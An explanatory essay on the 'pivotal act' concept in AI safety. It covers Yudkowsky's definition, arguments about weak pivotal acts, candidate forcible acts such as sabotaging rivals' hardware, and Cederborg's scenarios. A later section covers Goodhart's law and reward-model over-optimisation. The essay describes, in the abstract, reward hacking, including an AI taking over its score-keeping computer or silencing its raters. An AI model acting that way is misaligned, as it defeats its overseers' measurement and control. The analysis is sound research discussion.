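# Pivotal acts and the search for AI goals that are safe to optimise yet useful enough

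## What is a pivotal act?

A pivotal act is a deliberate action that decisively improves the long-run outcome of AI development. In most versions of the idea, whoever first builds a sufficiently powerful AI uses it for one specific task, after which nobody can destroy humanity with a later AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, described the concept around 2015 on Arbital, an online reference site. It spread among AI safety researchers mostly after MIRI published a series of debates on AI risk in 2021.

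The concept of a pivotal act depends on two assumptions and is of little use to anyone who rejects them. The first is that someone will soon be able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of what human minds can do, and that machines far beyond human ability (superintelligences) will follow. The second is that the default result is human extinction. Under these assumptions, a careful laboratory that builds a harmless AGI does little to reduce the danger, because a careless one can build a lethal AGI six months later. The *acute risk period* is the time during which some actor could build an AI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. A pivotal act either ends that period or makes a good outcome much more likely.

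### Some vocabulary

An AI's *objective* is the quantity that its designers train or instruct it to make as large as possible, such as points in a game or the approval of human raters. To *optimise* an objective is to search the available options for ones that score well. Arbital defines *alignment* as the problem of building AI systems "such that running them is a good idea". In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, the philosophers Dale and Saad describe it as the problem of ensuring that an AI has an appropriate set of values.

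An *agent* chooses actions for their effects on the world. A *predictor*'s only objective is to give accurate probabilities for observations or text. A chess program that looks for the winning move is an agent, while one that estimates which move a particular grandmaster would play is a predictor, even though the two often print the same move.

Designers choose the training objective, but they don't directly choose the goal the trained system ends up with. Training keeps whatever scored well, and several goals can score equally well until circumstances change. Evolution is the usual example. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left many descendants, but it produced humans who want sex, food and affection and who also use contraception. *Inner alignment* is the match between the training objective and the goal the system actually pursues.

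### The definition and its guard

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The opposite is an existential catastrophe, an event that makes a large negative difference on the same timescale. The standard example of such a catastrophe is a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, converting everything it can reach into them.

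Most good things fail the billion-year standard. Curing cancer fails because it leaves the world in as much danger from AI as before. Proving the Riemann Hypothesis and making a billion dollars on the stock market also fail. Arbital does accept human intelligence enhancement so strong that the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than any unenhanced person alive. It also accepts a limited AI that can upload people, which means copying their brains into software, and run the copies at something like machine speed. A third candidate is an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. Two cases are borderline: a world government with a strong monitoring regime for dangerous technologies, and a widely used gene therapy that brings anyone up to the equivalent of an IQ of 120.

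The definition is also "guarded", Arbital's term for a definition that someone deliberately keeps narrow because they expect others to stretch it. Stretching it anyway counts as a serious discourtesy. The page *Guarded definition* gives the example of a researcher, Alice, who argues that people are part of nature, so shoppers choosing food in a supermarket are an instance of natural selection, and an evolutionary biology programme should fund her study of supermarkets. Her colleague Bob switches to a narrower phrase, "ecologically natural selection", to mean birds breeding in the wild. If Alice then argues that supermarkets are ecologically natural too, Bob has no term left for his subject.

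In AI safety, grants create a temptation to present loosely related work as relevant. Suppose a funder worried about extinction offers money for "AI safety", but an applicant would rather write about self-driving lorries and unemployment because they can be sure of finishing that paper. The applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries more hostile to each other, and hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Every link might be true, but Arbital objects that the paper is only one of a great many influences on "friendliness of nations toward each other", so its share of any final difference is tiny. A machine that only proves theorems chosen in advance fails to be pivotal for a similar reason. It would help mathematics, which might help alignment, but it would leave the danger unchanged.

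Without a strict threshold, people can call nearly any useful project pivotal, and funding goes to work that academia would have done anyway. That seems right about how funding goes wrong. It is less clear that a rule of courtesy can keep the threshold strict, especially for a phrase made of two ordinary English words that people already think they understand.

### Fifty researchers and a deck of cards

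In the fullest example on the Arbital page, developers have an AI that can design and build molecular nanotechnology, but they have barred it from modelling human minds in any detail. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little error as possible, and the AI does this without simulating whole brains as test cases. The developers then upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal.

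At that speed, a century of research takes less than four days. In one calendar year, each researcher lives through 10,000 years, and the group puts in half a million researcher-years. This doesn't solve alignment, since the fifty might work for millennia and still get it wrong. But they now have practically unlimited time to check their work, whereas before the upload they were racing the rest of the world at equal speed. The upload is a pivotal act because it drastically changes the best strategy for everyone involved. Its contribution also isn't diluted by others, because these are the only uploads in existence, whereas the unemployment paper was one input among thousands.

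The example makes two strong assumptions. The copies must stay sane and cooperative for subjective centuries, and alignment must be solvable by thinking, without long experiments on hardware that runs at ordinary speed. If either assumption fails, the upload may not be pivotal.

The same page uses a card analogy to distinguish such events from lesser ones. A dealer draws cards from a deck that contains a few aces and many other cards. A red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well, and a black ace is one that turns out badly. The dealer continues until an ace appears or some other card stops the game.

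Most cards don't matter, because in a well-shuffled deck the chance that the first ace to appear is red equals the share of aces that are red, however many ordinary cards come before it. Adding or removing an ordinary card, or dealing 1% more slowly, therefore doesn't change how the game ends. A voice assistant is an ordinary card in this sense, even if companies do build them because, as some people argue, that is what consumers want.

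Two kinds of card do change the game. One is a joker that permanently keeps any ace from appearing, which settles the outcome, though not necessarily for the better. The other is a card that raises *q* from 10% to 90%, which is pivotal even though play continues. The fifty uploads are meant to be a card of this second kind.

Arbital says that a card that raises *q* from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. Read literally, "a large positive difference a billion years later" might well include this card. If a good future has value *V*, one percentage point is worth 0.01 × *V*, which is enormous when *V* covers a billion years of civilisation. The guard excludes the card because at 51% the outcome is still very close to a coin flip, and nobody has reason to change plans.

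A high threshold is also practical because nobody can measure a one-percentage-point change in the odds of human survival, so any project can claim one. A project that claims an eighty-point change has to offer a mechanism that others can inspect. Arbital concedes that sorting events into kinds would be unnecessary if anyone could reliably quantify each project's effect, but describes this as unlikely.

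The page gives no figure for how large a gain must be to count as pivotal. Forty one-point gains, each too small to be pivotal, could together raise the odds from 50% to 90%. Much of the later dispute over the concept is about whether safety could come that way. Andrew Critch accepts in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that humanity needs the pivot, but objects to getting all of it from a single act by a single actor.

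### How the usage changed

In older texts, "pivotal" covers disasters as well as rescues, so a paperclip maximiser consuming the galaxy counts as a pivotal event. This made some simple questions hard to answer, such as how difficult the easiest pivotal act is. Wrecking the world looks far easier than saving it, so the answer depended on which kind of act the speaker meant. By late 2021 researchers had come to use the word only for good events. The Arbital page now does the same, and uses "astronomically significant event" for good and bad events alike.

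People also use the term more loosely than its official definition allows. The FAQ page *What are "pivotal acts"?* describes an action that would significantly delay AI progress or limit who can build dangerous AI, such as using AI to destroy the computing hardware needed for further development. Yudkowsky's usual example, melting all the world's GPUs, is of this type. In conversation, the meaning is often reduced to "stop all other AI projects". A human attack on a single AI laboratory might count as a pivotal act in the loose sense, but not in Yudkowsky's.

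The shorthand is both too broad and too narrow. It is too broad because it includes a three-year delay with no plan for using the time, which fails the billion-year standard because the world ends up back in the same danger. A delay meets that standard only if it can last as long as necessary, or if someone has a second plan that the delay gives them time to finish. The shorthand is too narrow because it excludes the textbook case, the fifty uploads, which don't by themselves stop anyone's project.

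The FAQ adds that Yudkowsky meant only acts that use powerful AI. His discussions nearly always involve such AI, but the list on Arbital doesn't quite fit this restriction, because its first item, human intelligence enhancement, doesn't mention AI.

### Where the idea came from

The idea that one actor might settle the future is older than the term "pivotal act". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level", able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. It could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine or perhaps even a moral code that enforced itself everywhere. The idea attracted Bostrom because any singleton could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. He also warned that a singleton that went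 bad would bring down the whole civilisation, whereas when one state goes bad, others can overtake it or take in its refugees.

His book *Superintelligence* (2014) added that a project could form a singleton by gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014) defines as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". In the same post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that new technologies usually diffuse, and that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A pivotal act requires somewhat less than domination, since whoever performs it needs to do only one thing that the rest of the world cannot prevent. For some of the acts on Arbital's list, though,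 the difference may be slight.

The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel came closer to the later concept. His *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) proposed a system, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would hold dangerous technology in check while people worked out how to create something better, and its built-in goals would include handing over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. He returned to the proposal in a journal article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012). The Singularity is the hoped-for or dreaded point at which machine intelligence far exceeds ours.

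Goertzel took it as common sense that a nanny would be much easier to build than an AI that could safely take humanity all the way. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon disagreed. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, they thought that making the nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in a fully "friendly" superintelligence. Goertzel's list of goals seems to support their view. The nanny has to avoid actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of them, and to stay open to the suggestion that it has misunderstood its instructions. It has to do both for two centuries while running much of the planet.

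MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from the outcome it wanted. It argued that humanity knows very little about what the best long-run future would be, so it needs a stable period in which to find out. That requires first ending the acute risk period, in which AGI threatens to kill everyone. Ending it will probably take some new technology, and the most likely source of that technology in time is an AGI directed at a small set of concrete science and engineering tasks. MIRI therefore proposed aiming first for a "minimal aligned AGI", one with the bare minimum of capabilities needed to end the acute risk period. MIRI didn't use the phrase "pivotal act" in this account, but ending that period would be one.

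Readers misunderstood this in two ways. Some read "minimal aligned" as "minimally aligned", as if MIRI were recommending the bare minimum of safety work. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that developers should both over-engineer the system for safety and keep its capabilities to a minimum, because each extra capability is one more thing to align. Others thought the list was MIRI's own plan. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the list described what MIRI would be least surprised to see if things went well, and that MIRI was not trying to build an AGI.

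### The design question

The term "minimal" reflects the view, set out in *Minimality principle* (Yudkowsky, 2017), that the least dangerous plan is the one that requires the least dangerous thinking from the AI. This may not be the plan whose physical steps look tamest. A plan that involves alarming machinery but only narrow engineering could be safer than one that looks gentle but requires the AI to understand and persuade people.

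Yudkowsky had already distinguished two kinds of AI system. A "Sovereign" pursues its own long-term plans without limit. A task-based AGI carries out short-term goals that its users give it, which have the advantage that they can be finished. The challenge, as Yudkowsky (2016) put it in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, is to have it paint all the cars pink without filling the reachable universe with pink cars. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* notes that the advantage disappears if the system always prefers outcomes on which it has spent more effort, so the designers have to give it a goal that a limited amount of work fully satisfies.

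The concept of a pivotal act gives this line of research a standard for usefulness, which it had lacked. Building a perfectly safe AI is trivial if it need not accomplish anything. Arbital's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The aim is therefore to find a pivotal act for which an AI that can do it, but not various other things, would be much safer to build than one that does everything.

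Arbital describes two obstacles. Most interesting acts seem to require general intelligence, which is hard to restrict to one purpose. Specifying most interesting goals also requires capturing much of what humans value, because the AI has to know which side effects people would mind. The uploading example does fairly well on the second obstacle, because the AI works from a short technical instruction and never has to model a human mind in detail. It does badly on the first, because an AI that can invent a brain scanner and build it from molecular machinery can already do many other things.

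## How capable would an AI have to be to carry one out?

How capable the AI would have to be depends on what it has to prevent and how long its owners have to do it. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, the more hopeful of the two, debated the difficulty of alignment in a text chat that MIRI hosted. Yudkowsky sketched an argument that has shaped most later discussion of how powerful a pivotal act must be. The argument's premises are as follows.

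1. Once somebody can build AGI and scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels, there will be, at best, a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors have it.
2. During that period, those few can choose not to scale their systems to the point of destroying the world. Afterwards too many others will have similar code, and one of them will turn it up.
3. Humanity therefore survives only if somebody uses the period to do something that stops the later actors.
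4. Humans can't do this unaided. If they could, they could do it today.
5. So the first actors to build AGI have to do it with their AGI, which must be powerful enough for the job and aligned well enough not to kill everyone in the process.

In 2022 Yudkowsky expected weaker and weaker actors to become able to build a dangerous system, because computer hardware is everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He wrote that two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He thought an agreement among all the strong actors to hold back would only delay this, unless progress in both chips and software stopped everywhere.

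The conclusion follows from the premises, but these include two large assumptions besides the length of the lead. One is that a single reckless actor can destroy everybody, whatever careful actors have built by then. *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict* traces this to a belief that attack is easier than defence. If defensive nanotechnology reliably beat the offensive kind, for example, a careful developer could build defences and leave its rivals alone. But settling the matter for nanotechnology wouldn't help much, because a hostile superintelligence would choose some other weapon. A general reason to expect attackers to win, given in *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world*, is that a defender has to secure many weak points while an attacker needs only one. It isn't known whether defensive AI can make up for that, and nobody can measure the balance between attack and defence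 for systems that don't exist yet.

The other assumption is that humans can't stop the spread themselves. Yudkowsky hedged this with "so far as I can tell". The assumption also conflates inability with unwillingness. A few governments could close most of the factories that make advanced chips, by law or by force, without AGI. They haven't done so because they aren't convinced they need to, and that could change.

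Critch makes a similar point in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets every project continue, one of the others will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he denies that the first developer must therefore attack the others' hardware. A company developing AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and it can demonstrate them to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. If he is right, people in the year before AGI may be able to do things that nobody could do in 2021.

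### How long is the lead?

Yudkowsky did not explain how he arrived at his figure of three months to two years. He described it as the best case, in which people had already overcome many other social difficulties. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by about four months.

That is near the bottom of his range, but it measures something slightly different from what he had in mind. A gap between published models leaves out whatever developers keep private. It also doesn't measure the gap between the leading closed developers, which matters more for how long one laboratory would be the only one with AGI. Today's gap may also be a poor guide to the gap when the first laboratory has AGI. It could widen if the leader used its AI to do most of its research, or vanish if somebody stole the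 trained model.

The lead also limits which acts are possible, and a shorter lead raises the capability an act demands, at least if the act involves building something. Designing a new machine is a small part of producing it. Somebody also has to order the parts, build the factory, find out why the first version doesn't work and try again. A more intelligent designer would need fewer attempts, but suppliers and physical tests would still take time. A developer with a two-year lead might get through all this, but one with four months would need either an act that uses only existing equipment or an AI capable enough to bypass ordinary industry, which may be why self-replicating machinery appears so often in the examples.

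### Melting GPUs as a marker

Yudkowsky's standard example involves self-replicating nanotechnology that works in the open air and does nothing except melt GPUs, the chips that train and run most advanced AI. He chose it to indicate roughly how powerful a sufficient act has to be, and roughly how far it lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will seriously discuss. He thinks every sufficient act lies outside that window. He doesn't plan to melt GPUs, so he can use the example to discuss the subject and still reassure anyone it outrages.

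He said it would be a bad plan. The machines would have to operate in the complicated outside world, and their designers would have to get many details right. He had another act in mind that would be easier to align but just as politically unacceptable, and he didn't say what it was. In 2022 he called the GPU example a mild overestimate of the power required.

The example is a good test of alignment proposals: would the proposal align a system strong enough to shut down all the world's GPUs? Yudkowsky thinks that many clever-sounding proposals fail immediately, because the system they describe is either too weak or no easier to align than any other. The example is less helpful for estimating how capable an AI would have to be. Yudkowsky says it overestimates this only mildly, but readers can't check, because he hasn't disclosed the act that would show it.

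In a second conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed why this engineering would need such a capable AI. Yudkowsky said that, among other things, the AI would have to discard generalisations that worked before, find new ways to represent the problem, decide which questions to ask and plan how to answer them. It would have to do this in unfamiliar fields where real tests are expensive and good simulations more expensive still, so nobody could train it on a billion examples. He asked why a system that could do all this would fail to notice that the world contains humans, or the system itself. AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, had done only a very small part of such work, because it could not invent new concepts or use them.

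Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he expected people to get more and more out of narrow systems, for instance by training one to supply the simulations that another lacks. Yudkowsky replied that if a civilisation has too few samples to train the first system, it also has too few to train a second one to generate them. He admitted that he couldn't completely rule out an AI that does science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. If that is possible, a pivotal act might need a much less dangerous system than he assumed. Whether useful science can be separated from dangerous skills is a separate dispute.

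### Is there a weak pivotal act?

A *weak pivotal act* is a hypothetical pivotal act that an AI could carry out while still too weak to be dangerous. Finding one would remove most of the difficulty. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to be lethal, Yudkowsky stated flatly that no weak pivotal acts exist.

The claim is easier to examine if capability is treated as a single quantity, which is a simplification. Let *h* be what humans can do without AI, *a* the least that any pivotal act requires, and *s* the most that a system can have while still being safe through weakness alone. A weak pivotal act exists only if

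*h* < *a* ≤ *s*.

If *a* were no greater than *h*, people could carry out the act today. Yudkowsky's claim is that *a* is greater than *s*.

He argues that the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the developer trying to stop them. To overcome them, that developer needs a system that can do things its owners couldn't work out for themselves, and he holds that no such system is safe merely because it is weak. He adds that there was never any reason to expect a pivotal act that a weak system could carry out, and that people have looked for one without success.

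Superhuman ability in one area doesn't by itself put a system above *s*. AlphaFold also did something its designers couldn't do, and it was no danger to anyone. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the particular skills required to overcome determined rivals are themselves dangerous or bring dangerous ones with them. That is very plausible for the ability to break into any computer network on Earth, but less obvious for a system that, say, makes it easy to verify where the world's AI chips are and what they are being used for. The argument also assumes that the opposition is fixed. If rival developers or their governments came to want a halt, *a* would fall. Yudkowsky himself said in 2021 that his model of intelligence ruled out very little.

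The remaining case against weak pivotal acts is mostly an inference from failed searches, and its strength depends on how good those searches were. As an invented example, suppose someone starts out 30% confident that a weak pivotal act exists. If the search had a 90% chance of finding any act that existed, its failure should lower that confidence to about 4%. If the search had only a 50% chance, the confidence should fall to about 18%. There are reasons to doubt that the actual search was thorough. Few people have worked on the question, and anyone who finds a promising act may keep quiet about it, as Yudkowsky does about the strong act he prefers.

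The word "weak" also causes confusion, because in "weak pivotal act" it describes the AI rather than the act. *Is this a weak pivotal act* is a forum post by someone who had often seen the phrase "there are no weak pivotal acts" but couldn't find an explanation of it. The poster proposes nanobots that eat only evil AGIs, and wonders whether this fails because it is too active or because it is technically illegal. The actual problem is that an AI that can invent such nanobots is a strong one, however selective they are. The nanobots would also need a reliable way to recognise an evil AGI. The poster rightly notes that the nanobots might be welcome to other laboratories, which could then worry less about safety.

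### The candidates

Critch lists four ways a developer might use AGI to shut down all other projects by force: cyber sabotage, physical sabotage, social sabotage and threats. The table lists these alongside three gentler ideas.

| Candidate | What it lacks |
|---|---|
| An AI that only proves theorems | No known theorem would stop another laboratory |
| An AI that improves public debate | It is probably safe, but a careless developer can ignore it |
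| An AI that does alignment research | Careless developers might not use the results, and the AI may need dangerous knowledge of AI design and human psychology |
| Cyber sabotage of rivals' systems and data | It has to reach every rival, including those with offline systems and backups, and the skill is itself dangerous |
| Physical sabotage of AI hardware | It needs new machinery of roughly the kind in the GPU example |
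| Media campaigns that get rivals closed by legal means | They work only where public opinion can close a project, and they need an AI that is good at persuading people |
| Threats against rivals | The rivals have to believe them, and the developer has to survive the response |

The theorem prover comes closest to being safe. Yudkowsky imagined aliens who promise to hand over an aligned superintelligence as soon as humanity sends them a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He said humanity would then have a plausible way to survive, because a system with a vast stock of shallow mathematical patterns might find the proof without thinking deeply. But no such aliens exist. Ngo suggested that an AI might instead speed up alignment research, but Yudkowsky thought this more dangerous than engineering nanotechnology, because the AI would have to write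 AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

Forcible acts pose a different difficulty because partial success achieves little. The computer worm Stuxnet was built to attack one known uranium plant in Iran, and by a common estimate it destroyed about a tenth of the centrifuges there. A forcible pivotal act would have to disable AI projects all over the world, including some unknown to the attacker, before any could recover.

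A comment under Critch's post suggests that the required capability is better understood as a trade-off with political ability. The extremes are someone who could build an aligned superintelligence of planetary size in a basement, and so would need no political support, and someone who already ruled the world and would need no special technology. The commenter finds both implausible and expects any realistic strategy to need some of each, with more of one making up for less of the other. In the notation above, *a* is therefore lower for a developer with the support of several governments than for one acting alone and in secret.

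People disagree about how far cooperation can lower the capability required. Critch suggested that the world could reach an "AI immune system" through many institutions taking acceptable steps. According to a commenter's paraphrase under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky answered that this plan, too, contains elements outside the Overton window. The commenter wondered whether every practical strategy does. If so, cooperation can lower the technical requirement only after someone wins political support for measures that currently have none.

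### Why one act may not be enough

If a developer melted every GPU, the factories, the designs and the people who know how to use them would remain, so manufacturers could start making GPUs again. If the nanotechnology stayed active and kept attacking GPUs, chip designers would have a strong incentive to study how it detected them and to build processors it couldn't detect. Researchers could also try to train AI on other kinds of chip. Destroying hardware once therefore only delays AI development, which by itself doesn't meet the strict definition of a pivotal act.

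The economics of chips suggest that the delay would be hard to sustain. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* discusses trade restrictions, which aim only to keep chips out of certain countries. It compares demand to gravity and argues that keeping goods from where people want them takes increasing, and eventually indefinite, effort. A worldwide ban on AI hardware would face the same pressure from demand, backed by far more money.

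States would also respond. If a company used an AI to destroy all the world's GPUs, every government that lost property would be angry and have a motive to seize the AI. So the AI would have to be capable enough to handle the aftermath as well as the act. A developer with such an AI would presumably have further options, but it would then be using the AI to govern, at least in part, for as long as the danger lasted.

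*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* accepts this and describes a hopeful version. Whoever controls the first AGI that does what its operators intend declares a worldwide moratorium on developing others. They share the benefits widely to win governments' support, and use the AGI to enforce the moratorium with as little force as possible. They continue until they have used the same AGI to design and launch a successor that shares human values, ideally before a sociopath takes control. The first AGI's required capability therefore depends partly on how long it takes to design the second.

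A commenter on the same post thinks people use "pivotal act" both for taking control of the world permanently and for the possibly much easier task of keeping any other AGI from taking control for the foreseeable future. That seems right, but even the easier task requires monitoring every serious AI project in the world, and a system that can do so reliably isn't weak in Yudkowsky's sense.

### Time pressure from within

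Thomas Cederborg argues in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* that enforcement might succeed completely and still not give anyone much time. He grants the pivotal act nearly everything its supporters could ask for. In his scenario, a group of people keep improving a method for enhancing human intelligence, and try each new version on only a quarter of the group in case it has side effects. They then build a limited AI that uploads them and permanently removes the threat from all competing projects. The AI keeps everyone calm and sane, and guarantees that any later AI will pursue exactly the goal its designers choose. A majority can vote to launch a Sovereign, or to take away the vote of anyone whose enhancement has gone wrong.

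The group intends to spend a very long time studying what goal the Sovereign should have. Then the most recently enhanced members discover that the procedure has changed their values. If the others find out, they may disenfranchise these members, and if the enhancement programme continues, the next generation will probably have different values again. So the newest members can influence the Sovereign only by getting it launched soon. As the most capable minds in the group, they may be good at persuading the rest. They needn't lie much, since they can truthfully warn that each new generation might bring hidden changes in values. The group therefore launches a Sovereign with a goal that was already popular but that nobody has examined properly.

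Cederborg thinks this would be dangerous because people who can build an AI that reliably pursues a given goal may still not notice what is wrong with that goal. His example is a version of coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that an AI should do roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer. This version settles disagreements through a kind of simulated parliament, which gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and gives them more the more harm they want to do. The flaw went unnoticed for years, even though this version was fairly prominent.

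The scenario is elaborate, and Cederborg acknowledges that every added detail makes it less likely. He uses it to refute the claim that people can safely wait until after a pivotal act to study such goals, and one coherent counterexample is enough to do that. The scenario does not show how often the owners of such an AI would rush.

In his second scenario, which needs no uploads or hidden changes, a large population of ordinary people controls the limited AI, and launching a Sovereign takes a two-thirds vote in a referendum. One side has the votes now, but a minority with different values grows every year. If the larger side has 70% support and loses one percentage point a year, it can launch without the minority's votes for only a little over three years. It might well prefer a risky launch to losing control of the decision. A more capable AI wouldn't change this, since the deadline comes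 from the shift in voter support and the AI has already dealt with every outside threat.

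## Why does a goal become less safe the harder it is optimised?

In both of Cederborg's scenarios, the AI reliably pursues whatever goal its owners choose. Nobody can yet build such a system. Designers can instead train an AI on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they want, such as passing tests in place of good code or a rater's approval in place of good advice. They choose a proxy because it tracks what they want across the cases they have seen. The proxy becomes less reliable as *optimisation pressure* rises, which means the system searches harder for options that score well, for example by comparing more of them.

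The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the problem in monetary policy. In his 1975 wording, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, an observed statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A little arithmetic helps show why this happens and how bad it gets, which neither wording explains.

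### Selecting for error

Suppose each plan an AI considers has a true value *V*, but the AI sees only a score *U* = *V* + *X*, where *X* is the error in the score. If the AI picks the plan with the highest *U*, that plan will tend to have both a high *V* and a high *X*, because an error in a plan's favour raises its score. The more plans the AI compares, the larger the error in the chosen plan's score is likely to be.

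How much this matters depends on the kind of error. Suppose true values follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In one version, the errors follow the same curve. In the other, the score is exactly right for 999 plans in 1,000, but a flaw in the remaining plan adds an enormous amount to its score. These flaws differ so much in size that, among several flawed plans, the one with the biggest flaw scores highest whatever its true value.

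| Plans compared | Average true value of the winner, with ordinary errors | Average true value of the winner, with rare huge errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With ordinary errors, the highest-scoring plan is worth half its score on average, but searching harder still finds better plans. With rare huge errors, the search does better at first and then collapses. Among 1,000 plans, there is a 63% chance that at least one is flawed. Among 10,000 it is nearly certain, so the AI does no better than if it had picked a plan at random. A trial run on 100 plans would give no warning nine times in ten, because it would contain no flawed plan.

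David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law in 2018. The ordinary errors in the table are an example of *regressional* Goodhart, in which the proxy is imprecise. *Embedded Agency* illustrates this with picking basketball players by height alone. *Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a hard search reaches unusual options for which the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In *causal* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal share a cause, so raising the proxy directly doesn't advance the goal. For instance, informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it informative. *Adversarial* Goodhart requires a system that manipulates the proxy.

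Regressional Goodhart is the easiest to handle, because a designer who knows how noisy the score is can discount it accordingly. Extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate, because the relationship between the score and the goal can change suddenly for unusual options, and a pivotal act is almost by definition unusual.

### Thin tails and thick ones

The two versions in the table differ in the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is light-tailed if the chance of a value above *t* eventually shrinks at least as fast as some exponential as *t* grows, and heavy-tailed if it shrinks more slowly than every exponential. Human heights are light-tailed and stock market returns are heavy-tailed.

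*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applied the distinction to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the *reward model*, learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Training pushes the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting from the original chatbot, hoping that the reward model is reliable for answers close to those it learned from. They measure the drift as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called nats.

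With heavy tails, the penalty can fail completely. Suppose the chance that one of the original chatbot's answers scores above *t* is 1/*t*³, which is a heavy tail. If training makes the chatbot give an answer scoring above 1,000 one time in a hundred, its average score rises by more than 10, and the drift is only about 0.15 nats. If it gives an answer scoring above a million once in 100,000 times, the average again rises by more than 10, but the drift falls to about 0.0003 nats. The average score can therefore rise by any amount while the penalty stays as close to zero as one likes. If the very high scores are due to error, the chatbot's answers are no better than before. With a light tail such as *e*<sup>−*t*</sup>, either change would produce a drift of about 10 nats.

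Kwa and colleagues proved that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, relaxing the penalty makes the true value of the best-scoring chatbot grow without limit, provided that true value has no upper bound. They found similar results for a simpler kind of optimisation, which accepts any option that scores above a threshold.

The independence condition is strong. Suppose a score is exact for very good and very bad plans but noisy for middling ones, with errors more spread out than the true values. Even if the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores come almost entirely from middling plans with large positive errors, because those are more common than plans that deserve such scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives this example to show how easily intuitive repairs to the theorem fail. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's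 law* (2025) later introduced a way to classify the effect by strength without assuming independence.

To examine real reward models, the three researchers used two open ones to score tens of thousands of token sequences, some random and some written by a chatbot. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text that one of the models would wrongly score highly also found little: using the best result 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of drift and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. However, they couldn't search every possible text, and other reward models may have heavier tails. Training also may not find the worst chatbot that the theorem allows. Capping the reward rules the problem out but can distort the goal. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, has no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

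In the cases so far, the AI at worst does no better than chance. But *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) found that if the error has a thicker power-law tail than the goal, proxy and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores. And if whatever inflates the score also does harm, the top-scoring plan can be far worse than a random one. This is a worry for plans that act on the wider world, where an AI could get an excellent score by doing something terrible, such as taking over the computer that keeps its score or silencing the people who rate it.

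### What early experiments found

Measuring over-optimisation directly is expensive because people have to judge thousands of answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton instead used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on most of these comparisons. Finally, they optimised a chatbot from the GPT-3 family against each proxy and checked how the gold model scored the results.

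They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, the fitted curves for the gold score *R* were

best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

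reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

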